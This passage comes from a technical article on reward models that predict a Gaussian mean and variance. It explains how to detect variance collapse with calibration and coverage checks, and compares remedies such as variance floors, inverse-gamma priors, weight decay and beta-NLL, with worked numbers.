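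The effect on new responses also depends on whether all the variances shrink together. If every σ is ten times too small, a filter that keeps the less uncertain half still keeps the same responses, and precision weights stay in the same proportions. A deduction proportional to the variance becomes 100 times too small, but a developer could restore it by increasing its coefficient. A fixed threshold would let far more responses through until the developer lowered it. Neither adjustment helps when only some variances have collapsed, because those variances are too small relative to the rest.

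None of the policy experiments described here isolates variance spikes, so the claim that spikes lead to worse policies is an inference from the formulas. Fang and colleagues saw a policy get worse under PPO with a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons, but comparisons also leave the scale of σ free, which could have contributed. A direct test would train two policies using the same predicted means from one reward model, one with accurate variances and the other with collapsed variances.

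## How to detect a collapsed variance

A developer can test for variance collapse using a finished model and a few hundred held-out judgements. The held-out prompts should differ from the training prompts, because a model that has memorised its training responses can look accurate on near-copies of them.

### Checks for a model trained on scores

The simplest check is to compare the NLL on training and held-out data. Most models fit their training labels slightly better, so a small gap is weak evidence of collapse. In a collapse, the training NLL keeps falling while the held-out NLL rises, even if the predicted means are still improving on held-out data. The training NLL also puts an upper bound on the geometric mean of σ. Because the squared-residual term in the loss is never negative, the average of log σ is at most the average NLL minus 0.919. An average training NLL of −1 therefore means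 that the geometric mean of σ is at most 0.15, which is implausibly small if raters often disagree on a five-point scale.

The next check is to sort the training responses by predicted σ and read the lowest 1%, along with their labels, residuals and number of ratings. If the model predicts several attributes, each needs its own sorted list. A histogram should show log σ, because plotting σ itself puts all the spikes into one bar. Some programs add a constant to σ, which hides the smallest values. Zhang and colleagues add 0.1 to every σ to stabilise training, so a collapsed prediction in their models would appear as a σ of about 0.1.

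The third check divides each held-out residual by its predicted σ. The variance of these standardised residuals should be close to 1, and so should their mean square if the errors average zero. A mean square of 4 suggests that σ is typically half the correct size. On training data, this check can miss the problem completely. When each response has one label, the σ that best fits that label equals the size of the residual, so every standardised residual is 1 or −1 and a fully overfitted model has a mean square of exactly 1.

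The final check is to count how many held-out grades fall inside the model's 90% intervals, which extend 1.645σ on either side of the mean. About 90% should. Each miss counts once, whatever its size, so one extreme error can't dominate this count as it can the mean square.

The table applies the last two checks to eight invented responses, two for each of four prompts.

| Prompt and response | Predicted mean | σ | Grade | Residual / σ | 90% interval | Grade inside? |
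|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 4.1 | 0.05 | 4 | −2.0 | 4.02 to 4.18 | No |
| 1B | 2.6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.61 to 3.59 | Yes |
| 2A | 4.0 | 0.10 | 5 | 10.0 | 3.84 to 4.16 | No |
| 2B | 2.2 | 0.16 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.94 to 2.46 | No |
| 3A | 4.4 | 0.50 | 5 | 1.2 | 3.58 to 5.22 | Yes |
| 3B | 3.0 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.0 | 2.97 to 3.03 | Yes |
| 4A | 3.2 | 0.10 | 4 | 8.0 | 3.04 to 3.36 | No |
| 4B | 1.9 | 0.15 | 1 | −6.0 | 1.65 to 2.15 | No |

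The means look fine. They rank the better response higher for all four prompts, and their average error is 0.58 of a grade. But only three of the eight grades fall inside their intervals, and the mean square of the standardised residuals is 29. If the Gaussians were accurate and the errors independent, three or fewer grades would fall inside their intervals in about one in 2,300 such tests. A real test needs more data. With 500 responses, the standard error of the coverage is about 1.3 percentage points.

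Rounding could explain some of the misses. If an interval counts as a hit when it overlaps the range of opinions that round to the grade, response 1A becomes a hit, but coverage is still only four out of eight.

Coverage should also be calculated separately for small and large σ, because an overall figure can hide a difference between them. Both responses with σ of at least 0.5 are hits, but only one of the six with smaller σ is. If 5% of responses have spikes that always miss and the other 95% have 95% coverage, overall coverage is still about 90%.

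The average NLL of the eight predictions is 13.3. Giving every response a σ of 0.67 would lower it to 1.02, and multiplying each predicted σ by 5.4 would lower it to 1.04. The differences between the predicted σs therefore don't help here, but they do in some collapsed models. When Jordahn and colleagues predicted one of the orbital energies in QM9, networks with a constant variance and networks with a predicted variance had the same average error. After rescaling, the predicted variance gave an NLL of −2.28, compared with −2.00 for the constant one. A plot can therefore show errors growing with predicted σ, as they should, even when every σ is far too small.

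### Telling a spike from real agreement

A small σ may be correct, for example when every rater gives an arithmetic answer full marks. It could also come from a memorised label, or from a narrow Gaussian that often matches the grade because the same few whole-number grades recur. The table shows how to tell these cases apart.

| Cause of the small σ | New ratings of the same response | σ after retraining without the response | Similar held-out responses |
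|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | Same grade | Still small | Grades match the predictions |
| Memorised label | Often a different grade | Usually larger | Many grades lie several σ from the mean |
| Recurring whole-number grades | Usually the same grade | Often still small | Most grades match exactly and the rest miss by many σ |

New ratings give the most direct evidence. If σ is 0.1 and the mean is exactly on a grade, practically every rater should choose that grade. A developer could collect one new rating for each of the 50 responses with the smallest σ. If ten of these ratings differed from the predicted grade, that would show that many of these σs are wrong. If none differed, that would be reassuring, but raters could still disagree with the predicted grade up to about 6% of the time.

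If the data already contain several ratings per response, the developer can withhold one rater's grade from training and use it for this test. But the data must include the raters' disagreements. Zhang and colleagues note that the original public version of HelpSteer2 left out examples on which raters disagreed strongly, and they restored those ratings for their study. Testing on the filtered version would make a small σ look more accurate than it is.

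Retraining without the suspicious responses is a better test than retraining on the same data with another random seed, because a network trained on the same labels may memorise them again and produce the same spikes. If σ is still small for the omitted responses, their own labels cannot be the cause.

For recurring grades, the developer can compare probability masses instead of densities. If shrinking σ barely changes the masses, the exact value of σ doesn't matter for predicting grades, but it still matters a great deal if policy training divides by the variance.

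### Checks for a model trained on comparisons

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher mean. This metric can't reveal a collapsed variance because it doesn't use σ. Ranking by predicted probability gives the same accuracy, because under both the Thurstone model and PURM, the probability that the first response is preferred exceeds 0.5 exactly when its mean is higher.

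Under the Thurstone model, comparisons do not determine the overall scale, so a small σ is not evidence of a fault. A developer should train with at least three seeds and compare the runs' predictions on the same held-out responses. Suppose the median σ is 0.8 in one run and 0.1 in another. If the spread of the predicted means is also eight times smaller in the second run, the runs differ only in scale. Dividing every σ by the standard deviation of that run's predicted means removes this difference. If the runs still disagree about which responses have a large σ, the predicted variance depends on the random seed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the variance is meaningful, since the runs share the same data and architecture.

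The developer can next check the correlation between predicted means and standard deviations, which Fang and colleagues found to be strong in a model trained only on comparisons. Some relationship is natural, however, because on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible standard deviation is 2 for grades that average 3 and about 0.87 for grades that average 4.8. If several grades per response are available, the developer can compare the model's correlation with the correlation between the means and standard deviations of those grades.

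The third check is calibration on pairs where raters split. If four raters divided two against two, the predicted probability should usually be moderate. A stricter version groups pairs by predicted probability and counts the votes in each group. Suppose four raters judged each of 200 pairs, and the model gives one response in each pair a probability of 0.99. About 8 of the 800 votes should go the other way. If 80 do, the true share is nearer 90%, and the gap between the means should be about 1.28 times the combined σ instead of 2.33 times. The combined σ is then too small relative to the gap.

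Calibration can also fail on only one type of prompt. Sun and colleagues report that PURM had an overall accuracy of 84.2% and an NLL of 0.468 on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. On difficult chat prompts, its accuracy was 50.2% and its NLL was 1.020, well above the 0.693 it would get by always predicting 50%, so the model was confidently wrong on many of these pairs. This can also happen without a Gaussian head, as their ordinary Bradley-Terry model had an NLL of 1.040 in the same category.

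### Do Gaussian models recognise disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs on which raters disagree from pairs on which they agree, using models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 500 held-out pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An ordinary regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 grades barely could. The rewards it predicted for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 on average when raters agreed on a preference, and by 1.34 when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions.

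They trained two kinds of mean-variance model. One used the Thurstone loss, which ignores ties and preference strength. The other treated a difference between two reward draws as a tie below 0.5, a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference above 1.5. Training then matched the predicted share of each verdict to the raters' votes, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They also trained a classifier that predicts the probability of each of the five grades. The table gives accuracy and AUROC for finding disputed pairs.

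| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, Thurstone loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, KL loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-grade classifier | not tested | not tested | 0.659 | 0.648 |

On HelpSteer2, the AUROCs of the two mean-variance models differed by 0.009, well within sampling error. The classifier, which has no σ that could collapse, did best on this dataset.

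The Thurstone-trained model's poor accuracy is harder to explain. Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model with a similar loss on soft labels, and it was almost as accurate as Bradley-Terry, so the loss alone is probably not the cause.

These AUROC figures cannot rule out a collapse. Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs by the gap between the means minus λ times the sum of the two standard deviations, and they chose λ on separate data. If every σ were ten times too small, a λ ten times larger would give the same ranking. AUROC therefore tests whether σ is larger for the responses where it should be larger, but not whether its overall scale is correct.

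### Flipping labels on purpose

Another approach is to add a known amount of disagreement to the training data and check whether the predicted uncertainty changes. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training preferences and trained a new model at each level. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the majority. This is the right pattern, because fully reversed labels are as consistent as the originals.

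Neither of the two systems compared with PURM showed the same rise and fall. One was an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models, with the standard deviation of their rewards as the uncertainty. The other was BRME, with the variances predicted by its heads as the uncertainty.

The result is less informative about σ than it looks, because Sun and colleagues measure PURM's uncertainty by the overlap between Gaussians. For two Gaussians with the same σ and means a distance d apart, the overlap is exp(−d² / (8σ²)). Conflicting labels push the means together, which increases the overlap even if σ stays the same. With σ fixed at 1, for example, reducing d from 3 to 1 raises the overlap from 0.32 to 0.88. A Bradley-Terry model with the same fixed σ added to every reward might therefore pass the test too. Sun and colleagues did not compare PURM with such a model, and they measured uncertainty differently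 for each system.

PURM's test on unfamiliar text does not isolate the effect of variance. PURM had higher uncertainty on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat, while two other systems had similar uncertainty on all of them. But PURM's uncertainty is based on the overlap between reward distributions, and a change in either the means or the variances could have increased that overlap.

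To test σ, a developer should plot it separately, divided by the spread of the means. With score data, a developer can also check that adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to the grades raises the predicted variance by about 1. The test run should last as many epochs as the real one, since a shorter run may end before the network has memorised the noisy labels.

### What RewardUQ measures

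*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is a framework for comparing reward models that estimate epistemic uncertainty. It does not test Gaussian heads. It mentions them as related work, but assumes that each response has one true reward and that all the noise is in the rater's choice. The four methods it compares are:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added throughout a language model
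- a DPO-trained model run 20 times with different parts of its final internal vector randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout)
- a linear output layer with a Gaussian distribution over its weights (a Bayesian linear head).

*RewardUQ* trains these methods on three preference datasets and tests them on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear head led in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

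The framework calls a prediction confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. It then rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw),

where w is the ranking accuracy, CT and CF are the shares of all pairs with confident correct and confident false predictions, and α is between 0 and 1. If a developer used this score on a Gaussian head, the choice of α would decide whether it exposed a collapse. Suppose two models both have 80% accuracy. One has collapsed, so its intervals have almost no width and every prediction counts as confident. The other is confident on half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its wrong ones.

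| Model | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed σ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Informative σ | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

At α = 1, the collapsed model scores much better. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2, where the two models score almost the same, and only the score at α = 0 clearly separates them.

Its calibration measure for intervals can also miss a collapse. The measure converts the reward intervals into upper and lower limits on the preference probability, and penalises the limits only when the observed frequency falls outside them. If the predicted probabilities are already accurate on average, limits that have shrunk to match those predictions incur no penalty.

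## Preventing collapse with variance floors, priors and penalties

A developer can keep σ away from zero by imposing a lower limit on it, called a variance floor, or by adding a term to the loss that grows as σ shrinks. Either can give the loss a minimum, but the network can still memorise labels. The σ of a memorised response then depends mainly on the floor or added term the developer chose, and hardly at all on how much raters disagree.

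### Hard clamps and added constants

A hard clamp replaces any predicted variance below a chosen limit with the limit itself. PyTorch's *GaussianNLLLoss* applies one with a default limit of 10⁻⁶, which still permits σ = 0.001. A limit this low avoids division by zero but does almost nothing to prevent collapse.

The table shows how three floors affect a memorised grade. The last column gives the grade's precision weight, 1/σ², relative to that of a response with σ = 1.

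| Floor on σ | NLL of the memorised grade | NLL of a grade one point away | Relative precision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (PyTorch default) | −5.99 | 499,994 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | −1.38 | 48.6 | 100 |
| 0.29 | −0.32 | 5.7 | 12 |

With its default settings, PyTorch omits the constant 0.919 from the loss, so a completely memorised dataset would have a training loss of −6.91.

The clamp also applies only inside the loss. If the head outputs a variance of 10⁻⁸, policy training uses that value unchanged, so a developer who wants a floor on the reported uncertainty has to build it into the head.

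An ordinary clamp has zero gradient below the floor, so once a response's predicted variance falls below it, that response's own loss cannot raise the variance again, even if the residual later grows. PyTorch avoids this by ignoring the clamp when it computes gradients, but the raw variance of a memorised response can then keep drifting further below the floor.

The alternative to a clamp is to add a constant, for example σ = α + e^t, where t is the head's raw output. Zhang and colleagues' constant of 0.1 works this way. If the best σ for a response is above α, the network can still reach it by lowering t, so the optimum doesn't change. For a memorised response, σ approaches α without reaching it. The gradient that lowers t is e^t / (α + e^t), which falls to about 0.03 when α = 0.29 and e^t = 0.01. σ can rise again if the response's residual grows, though slowly at first.

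Clamping the variance to a minimum is easy to confuse with adding a constant to it. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.gaussian_nll_loss* describes the `eps` setting as a clamp, whereas an older PyTorch page describes it as a value added to the variance. The difference is negligible at 10⁻⁶ but matters for a floor large enough to be useful.

A useful floor also makes training more stable. In the earlier example with 4,096 numbers and a learning rate of 0.00001, updates to the mean began to overshoot once σ fell below 0.14. A floor of 0.29 keeps σ well above that threshold.

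But a floor does not penalise an uncertain answer as much as an accurate variance would. The careless answer A had a memorised mean of 4 and a true σ of 1, while the better answer B had a mean of 3.8 and a σ of 0.5. If the floor sets A's σ to 0.29, subtracting the variance from the mean gives A 3.92 and B 3.55, so A still wins. A also wins under the 1% quantile, by 3.33 to 2.64.

With comparison data, a floor on σ alone is even less effective, because the network can still lower the Thurstone loss by making the means larger. Limiting overconfidence therefore requires restricting the means as well.

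### Choosing the floor from the ratings

A whole-number grade contains rounding error. If a 3 stands for any opinion between 2.5 and 3.5, and opinions are spread evenly over that interval, their variance is 1/12, which gives a floor of 0.083 on the variance, or 0.29 on σ.

Dehaene and Brossard (2021), in *Re-parameterizing VAEs for stability*, use this floor for variational autoencoders, image models that can predict a mean and a variance for every pixel. Pixel values are whole numbers too, and the variance collapses on pixels that are easy to predict. Their bounded version also has an upper limit:

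σ = α + (ω − α) × logistic(t), with α = 1/√12.

For pixel values from 0 to 255, ω was set to 256, roughly the largest possible error. The same reasoning gives ω = 4 for grades from 1 to 5.

Their stability test provides little evidence about a floor that applies separately to each response. They trained models on only ten images, with a single learned variance for all the pixels, and found that this variance mattered less than how they handled another variance inside the model. The case for 1/√12 therefore depends on the rounding argument.

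The rounding floor makes the model slightly underconfident where raters agree. A Gaussian centred on 3 with σ = 0.29 assigns the grade 3 a probability of only 92%, even if every rater would choose it. The floor must also be in the same units as the labels. If a developer divides the grades by 4 before training, the floor of 0.29 becomes 0.072. If the labels are averages of three grades with independent rounding errors, the rounding variance falls to 1/36 and the floor on σ to 0.17.

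Repeated ratings can justify a higher floor. For two ratings of the same response, half the squared difference estimates the variance. If four responses receive the rating pairs (3, 4), (4, 4), (2, 4) and (5, 5), the estimates are 0.5, 0, 2 and 0. Their average is 0.625, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.79.

That average is too high to serve as a floor for every response, because some responses produce less disagreement. The smallest individual estimate doesn't work either, because two raters often agree by chance, which gives an estimate of zero. If opinions have a standard deviation of 1 around a grade of 3, both raters give the same whole-number grade about 27% of the time. It is better to average the estimates within broad types of prompt and use the lowest average. If arithmetic answers had an average variance of 0.15 and poems 0.9, the floor on σ would be 0.39 for both.

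The floor also depends on who gives the repeated ratings. Two ratings by the same person at different times measure that person's inconsistency, which would remain even if everyone had the same taste. Ratings by different people also include the disagreement that the head is supposed to predict, so a floor based on them is more likely to hide real differences between responses.

Without repeated ratings, a developer can base the floor on the model's overall error. Dehaene and Brossard describe a method by Lin and colleagues (2019) that first fits one variance for all inputs. It then requires each individual variance to be at least a chosen fraction of that shared variance. With a shared variance of 0.375 and a fraction of one tenth, the variance floor would be 0.0375, so σ could not fall below about 0.19. The shared variance should come from held-out data, because a network that memorises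 its whole training set also drives a shared variance towards zero.

### Learned bounds on the variance

Another option is to learn the variance limits during training. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, for networks that predict how a robot or simulated body will move. The predicted variance sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded on unfamiliar inputs, so they limited it to the range the network predicted on its training data.

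Their code applies two softplus functions to the logarithm of the variance. In terms of the variance itself, the steps are

1/v′ = 1/v_raw + 1/v_max, then σ² = v_min + v′.

The lower bound is the same as adding a learned constant, v_min, to the variance. A small penalty keeps the range narrow by raising log v_min and lowering log v_max. Chua and colleagues report that the bounds helped significantly.

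Limiting new variance predictions to the range seen on the training data addresses a different problem from memorised labels. If the variance has already collapsed on the training data, the bottom of that range is tiny, so new predictions can be equally tiny.

Memorised examples also push the bound down. For a memorised response at the lower bound, reducing log v_min by 1 lowers the NLL by 0.5. If a tenth of the training examples are like this, they lower the average NLL by 0.05. A penalty that adds only 0.01 for the same reduction is too weak to prevent it, unless other examples with larger residuals push the bound back up. The same holds whenever memorised examples at the bound make up more than 2% of the data.

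*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) shows that a learned bound can fail completely, using the released code of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. The simulator's output head descends from the one by Chua and colleagues. The code defines the upper bound as the lower bound plus a learned gap, so the penalty on the distance between the bounds affects only the gap and does not push up the lower bound. The loss is squared error on a sampled prediction, which favours σ = 0. On the recorded robot data, the released model's average one-step prediction error was 1,827 times its average predicted σ.

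The sampled squared-error loss caused much of the problem. On synthetic data with known noise, it produced a predicted σ 22 times too small, while the Gaussian likelihood produced one that was almost exactly right. In models that Singh trained on the robot data, 12% of held-out errors fell within one σ with the sampled loss and 43% with the likelihood, compared with the 68% expected from accurate Gaussians. The likelihood therefore did not fully solve the problem, though these percentages come from only four test trajectories.

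BRME and the regression version of URM use the same kind of sampled loss, so a learned lower bound would probably fall in those models too. A fixed floor could not fall, but the loss would push σ down to it for every response, including those the network had not memorised, so σ would contain no information.

The learning rate also affects how far a learned bound can move. Singh found that the logarithm of the gap between the bounds moved by about 0.94 times the learning rate per step, a normal step size for the Adam optimiser. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a bound moving at that speed would change by about 0.1 on the log scale in 10,000 steps, so in a short reward-model run the floor would stay close to its starting value. If log v_min started at −10, that floor would be σ = 0.007, far too low for grades. A developer is better off fixing v_min at a value taken from the ratings.

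### An inverse-gamma prior

A prior makes very small variances costly instead of forbidding them. The usual choice for a Gaussian variance v is the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

v^(−a−1) × exp(−b/v),

where a is the shape and b is the scale, both positive. Adding minus the logarithm of this density to the NLL of one grade, and leaving out constants, gives

loss = (a + 3/2) log v + (r²/2 + b) / v.

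For any fixed residual r, the derivative with respect to v is zero when

v = (r² + 2b) / (2a + 3).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a residual of zero, the best variance v is 0.2, so σ is about 0.45. As v approaches zero, b/v grows much faster than log v falls, which prevents the collapse. The table shows the result for other residuals.

| Residual | Best variance without the prior | Best variance with the prior | σ with the prior |
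|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (never reached) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The prior raises small variances and lowers large ones. Its most probable value is b/(a + 1), here 0.25, and the formula for v is a weighted average of that value and the squared residual. At a = 1, the prior's value gets 80% of the weight, so a = 1 and b = 0.5 is a strong setting, though it may look modest.

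How the developer adds the penalty also matters when a response has several ratings. Suppose a response has n ratings whose squared residuals add up to S. If the prior counts once per response, the best variance is

v = (S + 2b) / (n + 2a + 2).

The prior then has the same effect as 2a + 2 extra ratings with an average squared residual of b/(a + 1), which is four extra ratings when a = 1. With 100 ratings and an average squared residual of 1, the estimate is 0.97, close to the right answer. But if the training program adds the full penalty for every rating, the estimate stays at 0.40 however many ratings there are. Dividing the penalty by the number of ratings of the response avoids this bias.

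Most responses in a reward dataset have only one or a few ratings, so the bias is hard to avoid completely. A weaker prior distorts accurate variances less, but it also gives less protection against collapse on memorised grades. For example, multiplying the penalty by 0.1 reduces the prior's weight from 80% to 29%, but the variance of a memorised grade then falls from 0.20 to 0.07.

The prior can be centred on the average variance of repeated ratings. If that average is 0.6, a = 1 and b = 1.2 make 0.6 the prior's most probable value. The memorised answer A then gets a variance of 0.48, which is much closer to its true value of 1 than the near-zero variance of a spike. But the same formula gives B a variance of 0.53, when its true variance is 0.25. After the variance deduction, A scores 3.52 and B scores 3.27. A still ranks higher because the strong prior has made the two variances nearly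 equal, so the ranking again depends on the means.

The prior leaves the memorised mean in place, because the loss is still lowest at a residual of zero. A memorised poem and a memorised arithmetic answer would both get σ = 0.45 at a = 1 and b = 0.5, even if raters agreed about only one of them. The existence of a minimum also doesn't keep σ from being very small. With a = 1 and b = 0.0000005, the minimum for a memorised grade is at σ = 0.0004.

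### Constraints and penalties from Gaussian mixtures

Statisticians have proved more about these remedies for Gaussian mixtures than for neural networks. Hathaway's constraint requires each component's standard deviation to be at least c times that of any other component, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1, narrowing one component to σ = 0.001 would force every other component to have σ of at most 0.01. The likelihood would then fall because the mixture could no longer cover the rest of the data.

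Rocci and colleagues credit Hathaway with proving that the constrained estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true parameters as data accumulate. Choosing c for a particular dataset remains an open problem. A value near 1 can exclude the correct solution, and a value near 0 allows more spurious ones. Later authors proved for some mixture models that the estimate remains consistent if c shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate as the dataset grows, but this result doesn't determine which c to use with 12,000 examples.

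Hathaway's constraint is also difficult to build into the EM algorithm. Ingrassia's simpler 2004 version keeps every variance between √c and 1/√c, which guarantees the ratio constraint. However, the effect of these limits depends on the units of the grades. With c = 0.01, σ must be at least 0.32. If the developer divides grades by 4 before fitting, σ must be at least 1.26 on the original scale. Rocci and colleagues avoid this dependence by shrinking the variances towards a reference that changes with the units.

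Hathaway's constraint does not prevent collapse in a mixture density head that can fit every grade, because Hathaway's argument depends on some observations being left unfitted by the narrow Gaussians. If the head has one component on a 3 and another on a 4, it can narrow both equally, so the ratio of their variances remains 1 while the loss falls without limit. A ratio constraint across responses fails in the same way if the network memorises the whole training set, because all the variances can shrink together. Ingrassia's version keeps the loss bounded in both cases because its lower limit is a variance floor.

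A penalty on small variances can also keep the loss bounded, but its strength matters. Joshy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models*, use a variance penalty from a 2008 paper by Chen and colleagues. For each component, it adds

(1/n) × (S_y / v + log v)

to the total NLL, where n is the number of observations and S_y is the variance of the middle half of the observed values. This is the inverse-gamma penalty with a strength that depends on n. If a component fits a single observation exactly and gives the others no weight, its best variance is

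v = (2S_y / n) / (1 + 2/n).

With S_y = 1, σ is 0.14 for 100 observations, 0.045 for 1,000 and 0.0045 for 100,000. The penalty prevents an infinite likelihood at any sample size but weakens as the dataset grows.

Letting the penalty fade as the sample size n grows makes sense for a mixture with a fixed number of components, because more data should determine each component's variance. Rocci and colleagues cite proofs that penalised estimates are consistent, by Ciuperca and colleagues (2003) for one variable and by Chen and Tan (2009) for several. But a reward model with billions of parameters may be able to memorise every grade even in a larger dataset. A fading penalty would then allow narrower spikes on more labels, so the consistency proofs are no guarantee for such a model.

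For data with several variables, Snoussi and Mohammad-Djafari penalise each component's covariance matrix with an inverse-Wishart distribution, the multivariate version of the inverse-gamma. They prove that the penalised likelihood is bounded and falls to zero as any covariance matrix approaches singularity, but they do not prove consistency. In their ten-component example, the unpenalised fit had sharp spikes and the penalised fit had none.

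An inverse-Wishart penalty could help a head that predicts a full covariance matrix for several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. URM predicts a separate variance for each attribute, so an inverse-gamma penalty on each variance would be enough.

### Weight decay

Developers often penalise large weights in every layer, which can appear to make a special variance penalty unnecessary. A simple case shows how little protection this gives. Suppose that the head computes log σ = w·x, where x is the backbone's vector for a response and w is a vector of weights, and that the loss includes (λ/2) × (squared length of w). If the network fits every grade exactly and every response has the same vector x, the part of the average loss that depends on w is

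w·x + (λ/2) × (squared length of w).

The minimum is at w = −x/λ, which gives

log σ = −(squared length of x) / λ.

With λ = 0.001 and a vector of length 1, log σ is −1,000. The optimum is finite, but σ is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Keeping σ at 0.29 would require λ = 0.8 for this vector and about 3,300 for a vector of 4,096 numbers, each of typical size 1.

The same penalty is stronger against an isolated spike. If only one response in 1,000 is memorised and its unit vector is perpendicular to all the others, the spike improves only one of the 1,000 terms in the average loss, and the optimum is log σ = −1, or σ = 0.37. But if the vector contains 4,096 numbers of typical size 1, the optimum is log σ = −4,096, and the penalty no longer prevents collapse.

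The calculation also assumes that the head has no separate bias term. Many training programs exempt biases from weight decay. An unpenalised bias can lower log σ for every response without increasing the penalty, so if the model memorises every grade, the loss again has no minimum.

Decoupled weight decay, the form used in the AdamW optimiser, shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate, instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent. They differ under Adam, which rescales the gradient of the loss, including any penalty in it, but does not rescale decoupled decay.

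Under a steady gradient, Adam moves a weight by about η per step. Decoupled decay balances this when the weight has size 1/λ, however small the gradient is. With λ = 0.001, each weight could reach a size of 1,000. If the unit vector x has only one non-zero entry, log σ is then −1,000. If x instead has 4,096 entries of equal size, log σ is −64,000.

A normal training run would end long before this. At η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, decoupled decay shrinks a weight by only about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. If σ is still reasonable after such a run, the limited number of steps is probably the reason.

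### Separate penalties for the mean and the variance

Weight decay can work better if the mean and variance have different penalties and the developer tunes both on held-out data. Wong-Toi and colleagues used separate networks for this, which is how they mapped the five regimes described earlier. Their loss is equivalent to

NLL + A × (squared weights of the mean network) + B × (squared weights of the precision network).

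Testing every combination of ten values of A, the penalty on the mean network, and ten values of B, the penalty on the precision network, requires 100 training runs. They suggest searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ (in their notation), which they expect always to cross the region of good fits. Testing ten values of γ along this line requires ten runs. The line corresponds to A = γ² / (1 − γ) and B = γ. At γ = 0.5, both penalties are 0.5. At γ = 0.01, A is about 0.0001 and B is 0.01.

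To choose a setting, they find the one with the smallest held-out error in the mean and the one with the smallest squared difference between the predicted σ and the size of the residual. If these are different settings, they average the regularisation strengths and train a final model with the result.

The search gave good results on some datasets but not all. On the concrete-strength dataset, the selected model had a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 14.99 for a modified loss by Seitzer and colleagues. On data from a power plant, the modified loss was slightly better, at 0.03 against 0.04. On the housing data, the selected model had an error of 1.22, compared with 850 for the modified loss. But Wong-Toi and colleagues had standardised the data to a variance of about 1, so always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1. The search avoided an extreme failure on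 the housing data but did not find a useful mean.

A reward model usually has one backbone for both outputs, so a penalty on the backbone affects the mean and variance together. Separate penalties on the two output layers do not stop the backbone from memorising labels. A separate network for the variance would be a closer equivalent, but it would require more compute. Even then, the mean network would need its own penalty to prevent the general collapse described earlier.

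## Replacing the loss or fitting the variance separately

Floors and priors keep the Gaussian likelihood and limit how small σ can become. Other methods change the loss, or train the variance on different data from the mean. Several of these methods address a different problem, usually a poorly fitted mean, so a developer can adopt one and still get variance spikes. A developer can quickly check a method by setting the residual of one response to zero and working out where training then moves σ.

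### Beta-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues designed beta-NLL for the failure in which a large variance keeps the network from improving a poor prediction. It multiplies each example's NLL by a weight:

loss = w × (log σ + r² / (2σ²) + 0.919), with w = σ^(2β) and β between 0 and 1.

The training program treats w as a constant when it computes gradients, which gives

- with respect to μ: −r / σ^(2−2β)
- with respect to σ²: (σ² − r²) / (2σ^(4−2β)).

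At β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL, and at β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. In the earlier example, one response has a residual of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, and the other has a residual of 1 and σ = 1. The gradients for their means have sizes 10 and 1 under the NLL, 1 and 1 at β = 0.5, and 0.1 and 1 at β = 1. A larger β therefore gives the worse prediction more relative weight in training.

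Beta-NLL multiplies the NLL gradient by a positive weight, so the gradient for the variance is still zero at σ² = r² for every β. Once the network has memorised a label, r is zero and σ still falls towards zero. Seitzer and colleagues, who proposed it, point out that beta-NLL has the same optima as the NLL.

The weight does slow the collapse. For a memorised label, the gradient with respect to log σ is σ^(2β) instead of 1, so it weakens as σ shrinks. The table gives the number of steps under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, starting from σ = 1.

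| Loss | Steps to σ = 0.1 | Steps to σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL (β = 0) | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| Beta-NLL, β = 1 | 49,500 | 5 million |

A short run with β = 1 might therefore end before σ becomes small. Adam can cancel much of this benefit, because if the network has memorised most labels, the gradients shrink together but Adam's steps hardly do.

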